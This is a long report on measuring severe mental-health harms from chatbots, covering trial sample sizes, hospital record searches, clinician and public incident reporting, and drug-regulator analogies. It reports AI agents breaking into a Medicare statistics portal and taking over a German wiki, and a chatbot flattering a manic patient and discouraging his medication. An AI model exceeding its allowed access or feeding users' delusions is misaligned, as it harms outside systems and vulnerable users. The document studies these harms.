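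P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an event strikes one in 1,000 people, the chance that a group of 981 includes at least one case is about 62%. A trial the size of Fang and colleagues' would therefore have more than a one in three chance of including no cases. For a single condition of 109 people, the chance of at least one case is about 10%.

Finding no cases is also weak evidence of safety. If a study of n people finds none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 981 people that is 0.3%, which would mean 2.4 million people among 800 million weekly users.

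Averages hide rare cases too. If one person in 1,000 went from the bottom of the four-point loneliness scale to the top, the average would rise by 0.003, a tenth of the difference that Fang and colleagues found with heavier use.

To show that a chatbot raises the risk of a rare event, researchers need enough cases in both groups to rule out chance. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

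n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The next table shows how many people it takes to detect a doubling of the risk.

| Rate without the chatbot | Rate with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
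| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.05% | 0.1% | about 47,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 235,000 |

A large developer could run a trial with 47,000 people per group. At $100 each, the 94,000 participants would cost $9.4 million. But only 39% of the people who enrolled in the MIT trial completed it, and at that rate the developer would have to enrol about 243,000. The result would depend on about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other, so losing a dozen of them could change the conclusion.

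A trial is most likely to lose the people who come to severe harm. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row or didn't complete the surveys on time, and a participant who went into hospital in the second week would have been excluded on both grounds. Most of the 1,558 people who enrolled but were left out of the results were probably just bored or busy, but the published results would be the same if three of them had become psychotic.

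Year-long studies lose even more. Only 439 of the 1,182 people in *Living with AI Companions* came back for the second survey. The researchers used a standard correction that models who returns and adjusts the results, but nobody can check its assumptions about the missing people without finding them. Fréget and colleagues planned to test whether one group lost more people than the other, and to estimate how much the difference could matter. That is sensible, but the groups could lose equal numbers for different reasons, for example if people left the control group out of boredom while some left the chatbot group because of illness.

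Study results can also go out of date quickly. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in late 2024 and published in March 2025, and by August OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default model. A developer could avoid this problem by enrolling a new group of users every month and asking every group the same questions, so that it always had some results for the current model.

### Contacting flagged users again

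A developer needs far fewer people if it follows those at high risk. Suppose 10% of users flagged for suicidal planning are hospitalized or attempt suicide within six months, and a better response from the chatbot would halve this to 5%. A trial could detect the improvement with about 430 people per group. It would be wrong to give anybody a response that the researchers believed was worse than the usual one, so the trial might compare the usual referral to a crisis line with the same referral plus a message the next day.

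Contacting users would also show how accurate the detector is. If a developer interviewed a few hundred users it had flagged for signs of psychosis and a few hundred similar users it hadn't, it could find out how many in each group had been ill.

Consent is a serious problem. Someone who is suicidal or psychotic may be unable to give meaningful consent, and an unexpected email about their mental health could frighten them or be read by a violent partner. The company would do better to ask all users in advance, when most of them are well, whether a university may contact them about their health. Many would refuse, especially those most suspicious of being watched.

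Follow-up studies will underestimate severe harm if the people who suffer it are less likely to reply. Suppose 1,000 flagged users agree to a follow-up and 50 of them later suffer severe harm. If 80% of the others reply but only 30% of the harmed do, the researchers will find 15 cases among 775 replies and report a rate of 1.9%, when the true rate is 5%.

They could correct much of this error by phoning a small random sample of the 225 who didn't reply and, where users had agreed to it, messaging a relative. If they traced 50 of these people, they would expect to find about eight who had been harmed. Scaling that up to all 225 gives 36 more cases and a total of 51, which is close to the true number. Tracing 50 people thoroughly would correct more of the error than sending another survey to thousands. It would also allow them to count users who had died, as long as the relatives were willing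 to talk.

### Donated chat logs

Users can download their own chat histories and give them to researchers, who can compare them with the users' answers to a survey. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation, and it can cover several companies' chatbots. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), participants with higher scores on a depression questionnaire devoted 5.7% of their conversations to mental health, compared with 3.1% for the others. A comparison like this can't show whether the chats affected the depression. Researchers would have to repeat the questionnaire every few months and see whether the chats or the symptoms changed first.

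*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The researchers found these people through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group. Logs like these let researchers trace how a delusion grew message by message, which they couldn't do with a questionnaire. But researchers can't estimate how common delusions are from this sample, because the study left out logs with no sign of one, and some participants had already appeared in the press.

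People who donate their chats can consent only for themselves. Their chats may also describe a spouse's illness or a colleague's affair, and the spouse and colleague haven't agreed to share that information.

Donors also have to be alive, willing and aware that something went wrong. Relatives can fill some of these gaps. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of harm, 90 of them from somebody other than the user, mostly parents, siblings, children or partners. About 40% of the reports described the person failing to recognise that they were ill (a loss of insight). Somebody in that state is unlikely to volunteer for a study of AI delusions. About a third of the reports mentioned earlier mental illness, but only 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. That might mean chatbots harm many people with no history of psychosis, or that families are more likely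 to blame a chatbot when they have no other explanation.

Public posts are a kind of log that costs less to collect. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) matched Reddit users who had taken up AI companions with similar users who hadn't, and compared how the two groups changed over time. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a pandemic or the winter, but not the effect of a divorce that led one person to try a companion app. The people studied also never volunteered for research, and anyone who becomes too ill to post drops out of the data unnoticed.

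### Releasing safety features in stages

Companies often release a new feature to some users before others. If a developer chose the first group at random, it could compare the two groups while the second was still waiting. With hundreds of millions of users, it could detect much smaller differences than a trial with paid volunteers could. For example, detecting a drop in the rate of a harm from 0.1% to 0.08% would take about 350,000 people per group.

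If the company counted only signs of crisis in chats, it might conclude that a feature worked when users had merely learned not to mention suicide. To find out, it would need to contact a random sample of both groups and ask about hospital stays and other outcomes.

Phang and colleagues write that users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose to take part. Many people would agree, and would be angry to learn that a company had withheld a safety feature from them to see what happened. The reply is that companies already change their chatbots for everybody at once and learn very little from it. OpenAI released HH to all its users without asking them. If engineers need several weeks to release a feature anyway, choosing at random who gets it first exposes nobody to extra risk. A sensible compromise would be to announce such trials publicly, let users opt out, have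 an outside ethics board approve them, and stop early if one group is clearly doing better.

Users can also leave. If a new safeguard annoys people in crisis and they move to another chatbot, the remaining users will look healthier and the safeguard will seem to have worked. The developer should therefore count everyone, including those who left, in the group it first assigned them to, and make a special effort to find out why those users left.

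### Starting from the harm

Case-control studies avoid the need for enormous samples by starting with people who have already been harmed. Researchers might recruit 200 people who have just had a first psychotic episode and 200 similar people who haven't, and compare how they used chatbots in the months before. Suppose 40 of the first group had been heavy users and 20 of the second. The odds ratio compares the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

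(40/160) / (20/180) = 2.25

When the outcome is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so heavy users would have a little over twice the risk of everyone else. The sample is large enough to give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists, whereas a forward-looking trial of an equally rare event might need tens of thousands of people.

It is hard to tell whether the chatbot use or the psychosis came first. Early psychosis can make people sleepless, withdrawn and obsessive, any of which could lead to long nights with a chatbot. Patients and families looking for an explanation may also remember the chatbot use better than people without psychosis remember theirs. Dated chat logs would help with both problems by showing how much a person used the chatbot before the first symptoms. Researchers would have to collect logs from people with and without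 psychosis and examine them in the same way.

Researchers should wait to ask patients for consent until they are well enough to understand what they are agreeing to, which may take weeks. By then some will have left hospital and stopped answering calls. Those who still trust the chatbot may refuse to hand over their conversations. If a patient has died, someone else has to give permission and unlock the phone. If the patients who refuse were the heaviest users, the study will underestimate the risk. A developer can't recruit these patients by itself because it doesn't know who they are, but the clinicians who treat them do.

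## The case for clinicians and health records

People who become psychotic or attempt suicide often end up seeing a doctor. Unlike a developer, the doctor can examine the patient, question the family, test for drugs, read past medical notes and see what happens over the next few weeks.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to a London emergency department with his partner and a friend. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that scientists should study his brain. He later gave his doctors the transcript of a long conversation with ChatGPT. When he asked it what mania was, it told him he was "expanding". It also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, and he refused the drug, citing a chatbot's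 advice.

OpenAI may have had that conversation on file, but it could not have known that a hospital patient had turned down treatment because of it. His doctors knew this, and also that he had taken a large dose of magic mushrooms about a week earlier, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. They concluded that the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness and that any contribution from ChatGPT was speculative. A lawyer or reporter with the same transcript would have had less reason to emphasize the drugs.

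Clinicians can advise a developer on how its model should answer, or they can tell it about patients who came to harm. Companies tend to call both "working with experts", but only the second can reveal harms the company doesn't know about. OpenAI has organised a lot of advice from clinicians, but its public accounts of that work don't mention any arrangement for clinicians to report on their own patients.

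### Clinicians as advisers

OpenAI's Global Physician Network has nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed to the company's mental health work in 2025. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, and others analysed or rated the replies of different models. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI reports that they judged the new GPT-5 to have improved on GPT-4o most in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and least in those about psychosis and other emergencies.

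Some of the 71% to 77% agreement between these clinicians would have happened by chance. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of replies on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each rater disapproves of half the replies, they will agree by chance 50% of the time, and kappa will be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each disapproves of only a fifth, they will agree by chance 68% of the time, and kappa will be between 0.09 and 0.28. OpenAI calls the agreement "fair" but doesn't publish how often the raters disapproved, so outsiders can't tell which range is closer to the actual kappa.

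Some disagreement is natural, because good psychiatrists differ over how firmly to contradict a frightened person. A bigger limitation is that the raters predict how a reply would affect someone but never find out whether they were right.

OpenAI also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which it announced in October 2025. The council began with eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, and OpenAI listed six by June 2026. Most members study how technology affects people, especially the young. The council helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word its alerts to parents. OpenAI says in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that it remains responsible for its decisions, so the council can object to a product but can't stop it.

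The council objected to at least one of OpenAI's plans. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that it could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them that it planned to go ahead.

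News stories that OpenAI overrode its advisers are therefore right about its plans in January, but the company has not launched adult mode. In early March OpenAI postponed it, saying that it wanted to focus on other products. Later that month the company shelved it without a new date and said it would first do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date in September. OpenAI's reply to the Journal was about the content, which a spokesperson described as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

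Employees and investors had objected too, and the age-detection system was making mistakes, so we can't tell how much the council's opinion counted. Its members were arguing from general knowledge, and clinicians who treat people with an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot could have given them evidence.

### Two searches of hospital records

In Denmark, Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard looked for such evidence in the records of a psychiatric service that covers about 1.4 million people. They searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had generated, including "ChatGBT" and "chatboot" (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*).

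The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers independently read them for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to a patient's symptoms, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. The largest group, 11 patients, had delusions. Six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders, which chatbots can worsen by helping people count calories. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

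*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, but only for psychosis. The researchers searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related keywords, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then removed accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups, with a colleague to break ties.

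| What the notes described | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that worsened psychosis ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 |
| A delusion about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 |
| Neutral use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 |

The second row shows why somebody has to read the notes. People with psychosis have long had delusions about new technology, and counting every psychotic patient whose notes mentioned AI would have given 73 cases instead of 28. But some of the patients with delusions about AI may have been using a chatbot without their doctors knowing.

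The raters agreed on 86% of their classifications. If each rater used the three groups in about the same proportions as the final table, kappa would be about 0.79, much higher than the figures for OpenAI's graders. But because both raters read the same notes, their agreement suggests that the notes were clear and doesn't show whether the doctor who wrote them was right about the chatbot.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable, since 17 of the 28 were in their first episode. The number may be that high partly because doctors take a fuller history from new patients. If a man has had schizophrenia for 20 years, his doctor may attribute a relapse to the illness and never ask what he has been doing on his phone.

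A first episode also doesn't mean that the chatbot started the illness. The raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three of the 28 patients, and those three had previously been healthy. In 18 it had made existing symptoms worse, and in six it had become the subject of the delusion. The remaining patient fitted none of these types. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that no one has clinically validated this way of sorting cases.

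Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The release came a little over 17 months into a study of about 40 months, so about 16 cases would have come after it if they had been spread evenly. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o's flattery having done harm, but far more people were using chatbots by then and doctors had begun to hear about AI-associated psychosis, which could also explain it. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some patients may have used another company's product.

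The Danish researchers have the same difficulty. Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that staff awareness probably explains part of the increase they saw over time. He also called the 38 patients the "tip of the iceberg", because he could find only cases that somebody had recorded. Neither team can say how ill its patients would have been without a chatbot.

### What clinicians say they have seen

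Other clinicians have described their patients to reporters. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that in the first eight months of 2025 he had admitted a dozen people with psychosis after heavy chatbot use. Most of the patients told him about their chatbot use and showed him the chats on their phones or, in one case, on paper. Relatives told him about the other patients' use.

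In January 2026 the New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, which Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises. Most were negative, although some clinicians said patients used chatbots to practise social or coping skills or as a nonjudgmental sounding board. Clinicians with nothing to report were probably less likely to answer, so the survey can't show how often patients come to harm.

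A forensic psychiatrist in California reported that she had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies in a year, and that chatbot use had intensified delusions before the crime in two of those cases. That is a tiny sample, but it is more informative than a list of frightening cases with no total. Her cases also show that psychiatrists sometimes learn of harm to people who never used the chatbot.

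Some patients may appear in more than one of these sources, so we shouldn't add the counts together. A psychologist at Vanderbilt told the Times about seven patients whose delusions had escalated in conversation with AI, and some of them may be among the 28 in the Vanderbilt study. Another clinician described a health worker who came to believe that her dead brother was contacting her through a chatbot, and she closely resembles the patient in an earlier case report that Shah and Morrin cite. The medical literature also relies partly on the press. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a 2026 synthesis of published cases, includes a review of 36 cases from news reports.

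Larger surveys have asked about AI use rather than harm. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that as many as 77% of American psychologists say their patients use AI, including for fun or companionship. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that about a third of the society's members who replied had met a patient who used it for mental health. Much of the difference may be because the second survey asked specifically about mental health use.

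### What the records miss

A search of hospital records finds a harm only if the person gets care, the chatbot comes up in conversation, the clinician writes it down, and the search terms match the clinician's wording.

Many people never reach care. *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) reports that cost and long waits lead some people to use a chatbot in place of a therapist, and those people are less likely to have psychiatric records. Others die before anyone treats them. The London patient had a partner and a friend to go to hospital with him, but someone who lives alone might have stayed at home and kept using the chatbot.

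Patients often don't mention chatbots. Kahlon and colleagues describe a survey of Americans aged 12 to 21 in which 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Those who had asked for advice were more likely than other young people to have discussed their mental health with a doctor in the previous six months. Some of them probably saw a doctor without mentioning the chatbot, although the survey didn't ask specifically about telling doctors.

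Clinicians often don't ask about AI use, either. Kahlon and colleagues write that the question is not yet standard when a patient first arrives, and the Danish service didn't ask it routinely. When the subject does come up, the clinician may note only that the patient "talks to an AI all night" or spends too long online. The Danish search would have missed both descriptions, as well as any note that gave only the name of another company's product.

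Hospitals can usually find patients with a given illness by looking up the diagnosis, but researchers looking for cases of "AI psychosis" have to search the patients' notes for words instead. Most of the digital psychiatrists in the society's survey reject it as a diagnosis of its own, and they may well be right, since a chatbot can worsen several different illnesses.

Suppose that chatbots worsen psychosis in 1,000 people, and 600 of them reach a hospital. If chatbot use comes up in conversation with 30% of those patients, doctors record it in 70% of those cases, and a search of the records finds 80% of those notes, researchers will count about 100 of the 1,000. A perfect search would raise that to 126. But if doctors asked every patient about chatbot use and 75% answered truthfully, the ordinary search would find about 250. These numbers are invented, but hospitals should probably work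 on asking these patients about chatbots before they improve their search software.

Clinicians are also more likely to see some kinds of severe harm than others. They can notice physical harm from bad medical advice. In a published case that Shah and Morrin cite, a patient became psychotic after taking bromide that a chatbot had reportedly suggested. But people who have lost their savings to a scam usually go to the bank or the police, and somebody who left a good job on a chatbot's advice may not seek help at all.

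### How a reporting partnership could work

Doctors should start by asking every new patient about chatbot use, whether or not they suspect a chatbot is involved. They could ask which chatbots the patient uses, for how long each day, and whether any of them has commented on the patient's symptoms or treatment. Kahlon and colleagues describe one approach, in which the doctor treats chatbot use as normal, asks what the patient likes about it before raising concerns, and invites the patient to bring in conversations.

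Asking everyone would also give researchers a comparison group, such as patients with broken legs, which they need for a case-control study. It would take little staff time. At one minute per patient, asking all 215,712 patients in the Vanderbilt study would have taken about 3,600 hours, roughly what two full-time employees work in a year.

Clinicians already have some guidance on what to ask patients about their AI use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* covers why patients use AI, how attached they are to it and how it affects their lives. Carroll's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* reports on a JAMA Psychiatry paper that recommends asking. A German university clinic has asked patients seeking psychotherapy about their use, and the resulting study, *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, notes that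 estimates for patients are largely absent. These are proposals and single studies, and few clinics seem to ask routinely.

Routine questions could lead doctors to blame chatbots too readily. A psychiatrist who has just read about AI delusions may give too much weight to a patient's late-night chats and too little to his cannabis use. A standard case form would help by covering both. It should record the product, when heavy use and the first symptoms began, the patient's sleep, drug use and earlier illnesses, and who supplied each fact. The doctor would then rate how likely it is that the chatbot contributed, much as doctors already do when they suspect a medicine has caused a side effect. The London doctors could have used such a form to mark the drugs as the probable cause and ChatGPT as a possible contributor.

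No such form appears to be in general use. The Danish researchers counted anything that might have contributed to symptoms, while the Vanderbilt team counted only psychosis and divided it into four types, one of which fitted none of their patients. If every hospital used the same form, differences between their counts would be less likely to come from different definitions.

The next step is to obtain the chats. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients and include their chat logs, and Sakata's patients show that many people are willing to share them. The London patient agreed to publication and added his own account after he recovered. But his doctors had the log of only one conversation with ChatGPT, and they point out that he might have asked for this kind of encouragement in another. Patients who agree to share should provide all their chats from the relevant weeks,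 not just the exchanges that they or their families find most striking.

A patient may be too ill to consent for weeks, and deleted or temporary chats can disappear within 30 days. The London patient spent about eight weeks in two hospitals. Staff could help patients save a copy of their chats on arrival and seal it until the patient is well enough to decide who may read it. Patients can download the chats themselves, so the developer need not learn that an account belongs to someone in a psychiatric hospital.

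An independent body, such as a university or a public health agency, should hold the forms and the chats. OpenAI is defending itself against dozens of lawsuits, so it would have an interest in finding other causes for the harm. Patients might also reasonably refuse to send their psychiatric history to the company that made the chatbot. Developers could help pay for the work as long as they had no say in which cases the independent body counted.

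Pooling cases across hospitals would make patterns much easier to see. Vanderbilt found 28 cases in about 40 months, or fewer than one a month, but 50 hospitals with the same rate would find about 35 a month. With a few hundred patients, a research team could also report much more without identifying anyone. The Danish researchers couldn't describe their patients' exact symptoms, or give numbers for groups smaller than five, because readers might have recognised somebody.

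Hospitals already keep the records, and ethics boards have let researchers search them. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard proposes starting with case reports that clinicians write with their patients' consent. But no organization seems to pool such cases from many hospitals and send the results to developers.

The findings now reach developers slowly, mainly through journals and the news. The Danish records ended in June 2025, but the results didn't make the news until February 2026. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as its default model. An independent body could send every developer a monthly summary, and an urgent warning if several hospitals reported the same problem after an update.

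The developer needs an invented conversation that goes wrong in the same way, which it can run on every new model without knowing who the patients are. For example, clinicians could use the London case to write a test in which a sleepless user in an emergency department asks whether to take the antipsychotic he has just been offered. The developer should then have to tell the independent body whether it could reproduce the failure and what it changed.

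The doctor's rating of the cause has to stay attached to each case, because caveats easily get lost. The Danish study has an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), classifies the study as an incident on the grounds that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health and even suicides. The researchers had said that their study did not establish a direct causal link.

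OpenAI could start without waiting for a new institution. It already works with nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. It could ask those who still see patients how many they have treated in the past year, how many of those patients had used a chatbot heavily, and how many of the heavy users seemed to have got worse because of it.

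## The case for reporting outside the company

Even if OpenAI asked its physicians what they had seen, the company would decide who else heard the answers. A developer that looks for harm may find something that embarrasses it or helps the people suing it. Before the European Union had finalised its AI Act, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, predicted that AI companies would resist publishing figures on harm for these reasons. They also expected companies to treat data about how people use chatbots as a competitive advantage.

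Even an honest and curious company would see only how people use its own product. A man might ask ChatGPT about his medication and Claude about his marriage, then talk to a companion app until three in the morning. None of the three companies can see what he did on the other two products, but his sister could describe all of it in one report to an outside body.

People who never used the product have no account through which to complain. Stein and colleagues mention the idea of an ombudsman who would take reports of AI harm from any citizen. Someone who lost money to a scam could report it without knowing which model wrote the messages, and the ombudsman could look for other victims who received similar ones.

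Some harms may come to light only if people report them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The companies running those services could monitor their own computers, but they can't monitor what happens in a user's home.

### The Medicare portal

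A developer can know about an incident for weeks before telling the organisation affected. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September.

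OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 days, then knew for at least 29 more without telling the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period. To shorten the second, OpenAI needed a reason to report sooner.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information, so this wasn't severe harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), the company had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but later said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It apologised publicly on 28 September. On 6 October, when its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers, the company conceded that it had handled the incident badly (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026). Wanting to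 get the facts right is reasonable, but a company can send a short notice first and correct it later.

The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A body that receives reports needs staff who read them promptly and know which officials to tell.

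OpenAI kept another incident to itself. A group of its agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks.

Both incidents left traces on somebody else's computers, so outsiders had some chance of finding out. If a developer learned from a user's chats that he had become psychotic and didn't report it, outsiders would probably never find out that the developer had known.

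### Pooling individual reports

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, first posted in 2025, proposes a permanent system through which ordinary people, including users and their friends and relatives, could report problems with a particular AI product. In one of the paper's examples, someone reports that a model has been calling their partner a "chosen one" for two weeks.

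The system could be run by the developer, by a customer such as a hospital, or by an outsider such as a government agency or charity. A developer knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change the same day, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside body knows little beyond what people tell it, but it can go to the press or to court.

Whoever runs the system decides beforehand which kinds of patterns should lead to action, then pools the reports over time and looks for patterns. The paper suggests that evidence of widespread, dangerous flattery from a new ChatGPT model could lead OpenAI to restore the old one and investigate why its tests missed the problem.

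It takes some care to decide when a pattern is real. Suppose an agency normally receives five reports of delusions a week about a certain chatbot, and one week it receives 15. Chance alone would produce a week like that less than once in 4,000 weeks, so the agency should investigate. But if it raised the alarm at every count that had a one in 20 chance of occurring by luck, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year:

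1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

One system the paper describes uses a sequential test to avoid this. The system is designed to detect unfair treatment by algorithms, such as those that decide on loans. The test sets a stricter standard, so the overall chance of a false alarm stays low however often somebody checks.

Pooling complaints matters because an organisation can answer each one and still miss the problem behind them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes consumers' complaints to their banks, which must respond. According to the paper, no known enforcement action or new law has come from analysing the complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying trends.

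Government scientists monitor VAERS, the American system for reporting vaccine side effects, for any that people report unusually often. After COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors described individual patients with myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analyses of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. A similar analysis of chatbot reports might show that delusions mostly affect people who are sleeping badly, or mostly follow very long conversations.

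The paper also suggests why OpenAI responded faster to the flattery of April 2025 than to the delusions. Likes and reposts on X showed OpenAI that many users had the same complaint, which was a crude form of pooling. People described the delusions in Reddit threads and magazine articles, where each case looked like one person's story. The paper calls this explanation speculative, and the flattery was also much easier to fix.

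The paper lists several ways in which such a system could fail:

- The reports could be too biased or unreliable to use, especially if people try to manipulate the results.
- People may not report because it is too much trouble or because they don't know they can.
- The developer may ignore the findings, or hide them if it runs the system itself.
- An outside group may run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that the paper gives as an example, no longer exists.

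No public system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI, so nobody knows which of these difficulties would matter most. For severe harm, the biggest is probably that the people harmed don't report, which is why the system has to accept reports from their families.

### How drug regulators do it

Drug regulators have collected reports like these for decades. In the United States, a drug company that learns of a serious side effect not listed on the label must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug was to blame. Doctors and patients can report too, but aren't legally required to. A basic report needs only an identifiable patient, a person making the report, a suspected drug and a description of what happened. The company can add details later.

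OpenAI had no comparable duty when it received the strange emails of March 2025. If the rule for drugs had applied to chatbots, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report any email that described a serious harm, and a regulator could have compared it with reports about other companies' products.

Even with these duties, regulators learn of only a small share of side effects. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% went unreported. Chatbot harms would probably be reported no more often, at least at first, because few doctors ask about chatbots and many users wouldn't think to report a harm.

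Regulators can still learn a lot from the few reports they get, by comparing products. Suppose an agency has 1,000 reports about one model, 20 of which describe delusions, and 2,000 reports about all other models, 10 of which do. The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report about each is about delusions:

(20/980) / (10/1,990) ≈ 4.1

With so few reports of delusions, chance could have changed this number a lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 8.7. Because the whole range is above 1, many regulators would treat the result as a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

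The calculation uses the number of reports, not the number of users, so the result doesn't mean that the model's users are four times as likely to become deluded. If the model has 100 million users and the others have 10 million between them, the agency has received 0.2 delusion reports per million users of the model and one per million users of the others, which makes the model look five times safer.

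The ratio also depends on complaints about other things. If the company fixed a billing problem and 500 of those complaints disappeared, the ratio would rise from 4.1 to 8.3 with no increase in delusions.

The agency would follow up the signal by reading the 20 reports, asking for the chats and checking whether several people had described the same behaviour. It could then ask hospitals for similar cases and ask the developer to test the model. A case-control study could estimate the actual increase in risk.

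Chatbots are harder to monitor than drugs in some ways. A pill's ingredients stay the same, but a developer can change its chatbot overnight, and users may not know which version they used. Developers could help by including the version and date in every chat that users export. Regulators can also use prescriptions and sales to estimate how many people take a drug, but only the company knows how many people confide in its chatbot.

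### Databases of news stories

Much of the public record of AI harm consists of databases of news stories. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and the OECD's monitor scans the news for reports of AI-related harm. These databases help people find examples and can show that a type of harm exists. But because they draw mostly on the press, they overrepresent sudden, dramatic events, especially those reported in English.

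They also depend on somebody revealing the incident. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as Incident 1707 and dates it to 18 June, the US date when it happened. The Australian government didn't know about it until September, which a reader couldn't tell from the date alone.

A rising number of entries can be even more misleading. The number of recorded incidents depends on three things:

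Recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

If three times as many people use chatbots and journalists become three times as likely to report a harm, the number of entries will rise ninefold even though the chatbots are no more dangerous.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate these effects. An analyst first states exactly whom to count, what exposes them to the harm, what counts as a harm and what period to cover. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm in two periods and divides harm by exposure in each. The result falls into one of four categories.

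| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or steady | Rising |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or steady |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or steady |
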